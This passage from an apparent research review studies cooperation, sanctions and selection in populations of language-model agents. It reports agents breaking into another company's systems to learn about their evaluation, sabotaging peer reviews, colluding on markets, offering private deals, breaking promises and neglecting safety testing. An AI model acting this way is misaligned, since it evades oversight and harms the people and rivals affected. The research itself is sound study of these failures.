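A contract can replace a fine without anyone having to pay for enforcement. In the three-player public goods game, each player earns 1.5 if all contribute. A lone free rider earns 2 and leaves the two contributors with 1 each. Suppose the players agree that anyone who free rides must pay 0.3 to each of the others. The free rider then ends with 1.4, which is less than the 1.5 from contributing, and the contributors end with 1.3 each. The group's total is still 4, whereas peer punishment would have reduced it.

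None of these arrangements lets a player give up some of its own payoff to reduce another's, so the usual second-order free-rider problem cannot arise. But the mediation results depend on a mediator that follows its plan, and the contract results depend on enforcement from outside the population. Repetition needs neither, so the rise from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition is the most relevant result for agents without a trusted operator.

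Selection raised cooperation partly by removing models that used the arrangements badly. GPT-4o, for example, often refused to delegate to a mediator even when delegating was its best choice. Without any arrangement, GPT-4o lost out for a different reason, which was that it cooperated more than the other models and they exploited it. All six models started out equally common, so the calculation does not show whether a rare cooperative model could spread among defectors.

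Tewolde and colleagues could not include reputation in the selection test. Before selection, reputation raised the average payoff to only 0.32 when players saw their partners' past moves, and to only 0.23 when they also saw the history of those partners' partners. In Vallinder and Hughes' donor game, by contrast, the longer history helped cooperation. The difference may come from the models or the games, but it is another reason not to assume that the donor game results hold for newer models.

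### Larger populations and costly judgment

Most of these simulations have 20 agents or fewer, so chance can easily eliminate a strategy. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) shows how to study larger populations. A model writes each agent's strategy once, as program code, with instructions to favour either the group or the individual agent. Developers can inspect the code before using it, and it then plays without further calls to the model, which makes it practical to simulate hundreds of agents. However, the agents are anonymous and can't communicate, which rules out sanctions that depend on reputation or discussion.

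*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) gives agents different moral dispositions and lets them compete to survive. Selfish agents did badly in every setting, and some attacked each other pre-emptively. Agents that help only those who help others did best when dispositions were visible and agents could interact a lot. When dispositions were hidden, agents that helped everyone did better, because judging others took more effort. Sanctioning requires the same kind of judgment, so agents that leave the judging to others could gain an advantage even before anyone pays to impose a fine.

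### Selecting agents or selecting rules

The table compares what selection acted on in the main experiments.

| Study | What selection keeps or copies | Score | Is punishing optional? | Does punishing lower that score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Agents and their strategy texts | The agent's own resources | Yes | Yes |
| Warnakulasuriya and colleagues | Assigned strategies | The agent's own payoff | Only by copying another strategy | Yes |
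| *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* | One constitution for all | The society's productivity and survival, minus conflict | The rules allow attacks only in self-defense | Yes, for the whole society |
| Niranjani and colleagues | One constitution for all | The society's wealth and survival, minus punishment | No, the evolved rules require it | Yes, for the whole society |
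| Kumar and colleagues | One constitution per faction | The faction's use of the pool and survival, minus its own free riding | No, the initial rules require it | Not directly |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Models | The model's own average payoff | There is no paid punishment | – |

Niranjani and colleagues gave every agent in a society the same rules in their search, so they did not test whether second-order free riders would displace agents that follow the punishment rule.

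An example from their game shows what could happen. Suppose one of six agents contributes nothing in a round and the other five contribute 10 tokens each. Before punishment, the free rider has 22.5 tokens and the others have 12.5. If four of the contributors each spend a token on punishing it, the payoffs are:

| Agent | Tokens after punishment |
|---|---|
| Contributor that does not punish | 12.5 |
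| Contributor that punishes | 11.5 |
| Free rider | 10.5 |

The punishment works because the free rider ends with fewer than the 15 tokens it would have had if it had contributed. But selection would favour the contributor that saved one token by not punishing, even if an operator only removed the poorest agents. If the agents were otherwise identical, the operator would remove the free rider first and the four punishers next, and that contributor would stay.

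## What do the results imply for training agents in populations?

Whoever trains or selects agents chooses the score that determines what gets copied. If the operator in the last example kept or dropped whole teams instead of single agents, the contributor that left the punishing to others would have no advantage over its teammates.

### Whose score to select on

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies the Price equation, a standard formula in evolutionary biology, to organizations that include AI agents. It splits the effect of selection into a part that acts between groups and a part that acts within them:

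w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)]

Here z is 1 for an agent that contributes and 0 for one that doesn't, w is the agent's payoff, and W and Z are the averages of w and z in its group. Across the whole population, w̄ is the average payoff and Δz̄ is the change in the share of contributors if agents are copied in proportion to payoff.

Suppose two groups play the four-player game from the first section. One has three contributors, who earn 24 each, and a free rider, who earns 44. The other has one contributor, who earns 8, and three free riders, who earn 28 each. The between-group term is +0.75 and the within-group term is −3.75. Dividing their sum by the average payoff of 26 gives a fall in the share of contributors from 50% to about 38%. If the operator copied whole teams in proportion to their average earnings, only the between-group term would remain, and the share would rise to about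 53%.

Some developers already train teams of language models on a shared score. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), every agent learns from one collective reward, with no credit for individual contributions. A punisher then loses nothing relative to its teammates, which removes the second-order free-rider problem during training. The problem can return after deployment if users choose agents one at a time.

A shared score also rewards agents that do nothing. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that agents get the same learning signal even when one of them contributes little or harms the result. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes such "lazy agents" as a persistent problem.

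The counterfactual method credits each agent with how much worse the result would be without its contribution, holding the other agents' behavior fixed. This should expose lazy agents, but it would probably undervalue enforcement, because a fine is useful only if it changes what others do. In the four-player game, removing one contributor's 3-token punishment raises the group's total for that round by 12. The punisher would therefore be credited with −12 for punishing, even if the free rider contributed in every later round.

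Shapley values average an agent's effect over the possible combinations of teammates. They could capture deterrence if the developer reran the whole game for each combination, but ten agents form 1,024 combinations, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls the method intractable for large industrial teams.

### The other design choices

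The table sets out what the evidence predicts for each choice. "Models" here means mathematical models and simple simulations.

| Condition | Predicted outcome | Where shown | Closest test in AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on each agent's payoff | Punishers lose ground to contributors that don't punish | Models only | Vallinder and Hughes allowed punishment, but their most cooperative agents almost never used it |
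| Selection on a team or on one set of rules | Enforcement can last, because no agent gains by dropping it | Models; partly tested in AI agents | Niranjani and colleagues evolved a rule that requires punishment |
| Agents can leave | Punishers can spread from rarity if leaving pays more than universal defection and small projects succeed | Models only | *Corrupted by Reasoning* let agents choose a group, without selection |
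| Agents see a fund before they act | A minority of payers sustains cooperation | Models only | None known |
| An operator pays the punishers | Agents learn to punish while the payments last | Tested in AI agents | Köster and colleagues; Dasgupta and Musolesi |
| Agents pay for a fund that fines non-payers | The fund lasts, though its fees may use up much of the gain | Models and people | None known |
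| Agents can punish contributors | Punishment often stops favouring cooperation | Models and people | Teo found that three of six language models mainly punished high contributors |
| More variation between copies | Mixed results for peer punishment; a strict fund tolerates much more | Models only | None known for punishment |

If an operator has to select agents individually, the models support using a fund that is visible to agents before they act, fines non-payers, and cannot fine paying contributors. Nobody appears to have tested this combination in AI agents under selection. Restricting whom the fund can fine is easy in software, but it requires a reliable record of who contributed.

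An operator could also slow the drift away from punishment by introducing a few free riders, but only if it reimbursed the punishers or if agents fined those who failed to punish.

### How AI populations differ from the models

The biggest difference between AI agents and the agents in the evolutionary models is that a developer can copy AI agents. Every agent can be given the same weights and an instruction to punish, so punishers never have to start out rare and spread. If nobody changes the weights or prompts, drift and selection have no other strategies to act on. This eases the second-order problem, but only while the developer controls every copy, because variation returns once users can edit prompts or switch models. A single update can also change every copy at once, whereas a mutation in the evolutionary models starts with one agent.

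Identical agents also tend to do the same thing at the same time. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had 16 agents send jobs to two servers. One server had recovered from a failure, but a delayed report still listed it as down. In one test, nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents learned that a request to the recovered server had succeeded. In all 24 runs that included a description of how the server could recover, all nine chose the recovered server, which had room for six, and left the other server idle. They completed six of a possible eight jobs.

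Copies could waste punishment in the same way. In the four-player game, it takes four deduction points to cancel a free rider's gain, and these lower the group's total by 16 tokens. If three identical contributors each assign four points, the group loses 48 tokens. If each expects the others to punish, nobody does. Ezaki and colleagues found that giving agents different numbers, with no instructions on how to use them, spread requests more evenly with two other models. A rota that assigned each case to one agent might also spread enforcement more evenly, but this is untested.

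Shared training can help make punishers common from the start, but it can also lead every agent to make the same mistakes. If ten copies of a model mistake the same harmless act for an offence, all ten may fine the agent that did it. Törnberg warns that agreement among agents built on the same model may provide little independent evidence, and suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and model families.

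Complete logs help with second-order punishment because they show who failed to punish as well as who failed to contribute. But someone still has to act on the logs, and they miss whatever happens outside the recorded channels. Because operators can replace agents, Törnberg recommends holding identifiable people or organizations accountable, using records of what their agents did and which models the agents ran on.

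Editable rewards and imposed enforcers mostly shift the burden of enforcement to the designer, and enforcement ends when the designer stops supplying the bonuses or running the enforcer. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) found an exception among simple learning agents. A planning agent added rewards and penalties, and in certain games cooperation remained stable after the planner was switched off. Cooperation is unlikely to persist without the planner in a one-round public goods game, where free riding gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the others do.

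### Making one agent responsible for checking

Agents can neglect enforcement even when it does not reduce their payoff. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found across 12 tasks that teams of agents achieved business goals better than single agents but were less aligned. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

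In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both requirements and had to choose between them.

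One study compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than that of single agents. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a model's behavior on its own, or in one kind of team, doesn't reliably predict how its teams will behave elsewhere.

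Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix harm when they found it. They often treated problems outside their assigned part as someone else's responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Peer review did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.
- A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.
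- Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not work in the sepsis task.
- Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, often worked.
- Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification worked most reliably.

Across models in the sepsis task, single agents scored about 24 points higher than ordinary teams, and teams with a safety lead scored about 26 points higher. After Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, these advantages shrank to about 4 and 6 points. This suggests the safety lead helped mainly by making sure someone checked. The evidence was weaker for the news recommender, and all the models came from Anthropic.

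No agent in these teams paid a fee or faced removal for low earnings, so the experiment does not test the second-order free-rider problem. It shows that agents can leave checking to others simply because it falls outside their role. Under selection, a safety lead could also look unproductive if an operator scored coders by how much code they finished. Scoring the whole team, or giving the lead a separate score, would avoid this.

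### Paid enforcers and hidden punishment

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five agents in which one agent, the manager, had the power to punish. Only the manager saw what each agent contributed, and it could spend its own tokens to take three times as many from a worker. Groups of Grok 3 agents cooperated in 16% of decisions without a manager and 100% with one. For Qwen Plus, cooperation rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%.

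The manager's effect on cooperation is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because agents in the groups with managers could also message each other, while those in the comparison groups could not. Messaging alone raised cooperation to about 95% for Grok and 62% for Qwen. In addition, any contribution above zero counted as cooperation.

Groups containing different models are a fairer comparison, because their agents could talk with or without a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen, and by 0.5 points in the one mix without Qwen.

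Paying the manager a salary led agents from more models to privately offer deals, such as favours in exchange for votes. Only Claude and Qwen agents did this when the manager was unpaid, but Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents joined them when there was a salary. Payment can overcome an enforcer's reluctance to punish, but it also makes the position worth competing for. Elections gave little protection against a bad enforcer, since groups running a single model never replaced their manager and mixed groups did so in only 4 of 48 elections.

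Hiding who had punished whom seemed to make agents less honest. The share of promises broken rose from 0% to 4.3% for Grok agents and from 0% to 2.4% for GPT-4o agents. Each condition had only five runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

### How enforcement can go wrong

Punishment can keep a norm in place after the norm stops being useful. The constitution that Niranjani and colleagues evolved failed in this way when contributions began to destroy value. At a multiplier of 0.75, each of six agents would gain 2.5 tokens a round if they all stopped contributing 10. An agent that stopped alone would save 8.75 tokens, but it would lose 15 if the other five followed the rule and each spent a token to punish it, so no agent could profit by stopping first. A rule that expires unless agents or their operators renew it would give them a chance to stop together.

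The same incentives can protect a norm that was harmful from the start. Törnberg reports that in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, about 700 of the 1,200 agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about how they were being evaluated. If the agents had been able to punish each other, the remaining 500 or so could have lost payoff by staying out. Better enforcement among agents is therefore dangerous if humans can't see or change what the agents enforce.

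Agents may also use punishment against competitors. Suppose an agent spends 1 token to make a rival lose 3. In a pool of three, the other two agents lose an average of 1.5 tokens, so the punisher improves its score relative to their average, even if its target did nothing wrong. In a pool of 20, the others lose an average of only 0.16 tokens, so the punisher's relative score drops. Selecting the best agents from small pools can therefore reward spite, and comparing scores across many groups reduces the incentive to punish rivals.

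*When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) found something similar in a simulation of peer review, where 50 language model agents, ten of them in two rings of allies, could sabotage rivals' papers. In one version, DeepSeek agents in a ring took 75% of their chances to sabotage outsiders, compared with 12% for reviewers outside the rings. Even when their goal gave them no reason to favour the ring, they sabotaged 39% of the time. Removing the incentive may therefore not be enough to stop the sabotage. Törnberg's proposals to separate those who produce work from those who judge it, and to allow independent appeals, would also limit what a biased enforcer could do.

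### Governed systems, better models or fixed rules

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that safety researchers should test agent societies together with the rules that govern them. A model that behaves well alone may not do so under a particular set of rules. The paper proposes varying the models, tasks, shared resources, group membership, enforcement methods and ways a group can recover after a conflict.

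The paper recommends sanctions that are understandable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, rather than more punishment. In the four-player game, a proportional fine would be just over 12 tokens, enough to make free riding unprofitable without destroying many more tokens than necessary. A reversible sanction would restore a free rider's standing once it resumes contributing. Selection makes this harder, because an operator that deletes an offender after one bad round gives it no chance to reform. The paper's conference poster adds that humans should have a say in the values built into these institutions for as long as humans bear the consequences.

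An opposing view is that developers should rely on training models to care about others. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, model an agent that maximises

own payoff + λ × total payoff of the group

where λ measures how much weight it gives to the group. In the four-player game, each token contributed lowers the giver's payoff by 0.6 and raises the group's total by 0.6. An agent therefore contributes without any threat of punishment if λ is above 1.

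Huang and colleagues prove that rules alone cannot achieve the best outcome when they must treat alike situations that call for different actions. Sufficiently prosocial agents (those with a large enough λ) can achieve it. The proof assumes that, in some of these situations, no available rule makes the best outcome stable among selfish agents, so its practical importance depends on how often that happens. In the paper's simulations with language models, prosocial agents managed shared resources better than selfish ones under every type of contract.

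Selection on individual payoff threatens this solution too, because it favours free riders over prosocial contributors. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless agents can verify each other's cooperativeness. Three of them, Huang, Truong and Jin, also worked on the ICML paper, so they evidently see training and institutions as complementary.

Others favour fixed rules enforced from outside. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which two language model firms could collude by dividing up the products between them. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs. A ban written into the prompt did not reliably reduce it. A public rulebook with an outside enforcer and a permanent log cut it to 5.6%. The enforcer protected buyers from cooperation between the firms, and the firms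 had no reason to fund that protection themselves.

The framework paper behind this experiment, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), aims to set sanctions so that obeying is each agent's best choice whatever its preferences. That works only if agents respond to sanctions. In a tournament in *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for points by choosing content, some of it harmful. They kept making harmful choices at high rates whether or not they had been penalized in the previous round, though nine of the ten would have scored higher without them. Penalties that fail to deter an agent can still change a population through selection. The two most harmful agents finished last, so an operator that dropped low scorers would have removed them.
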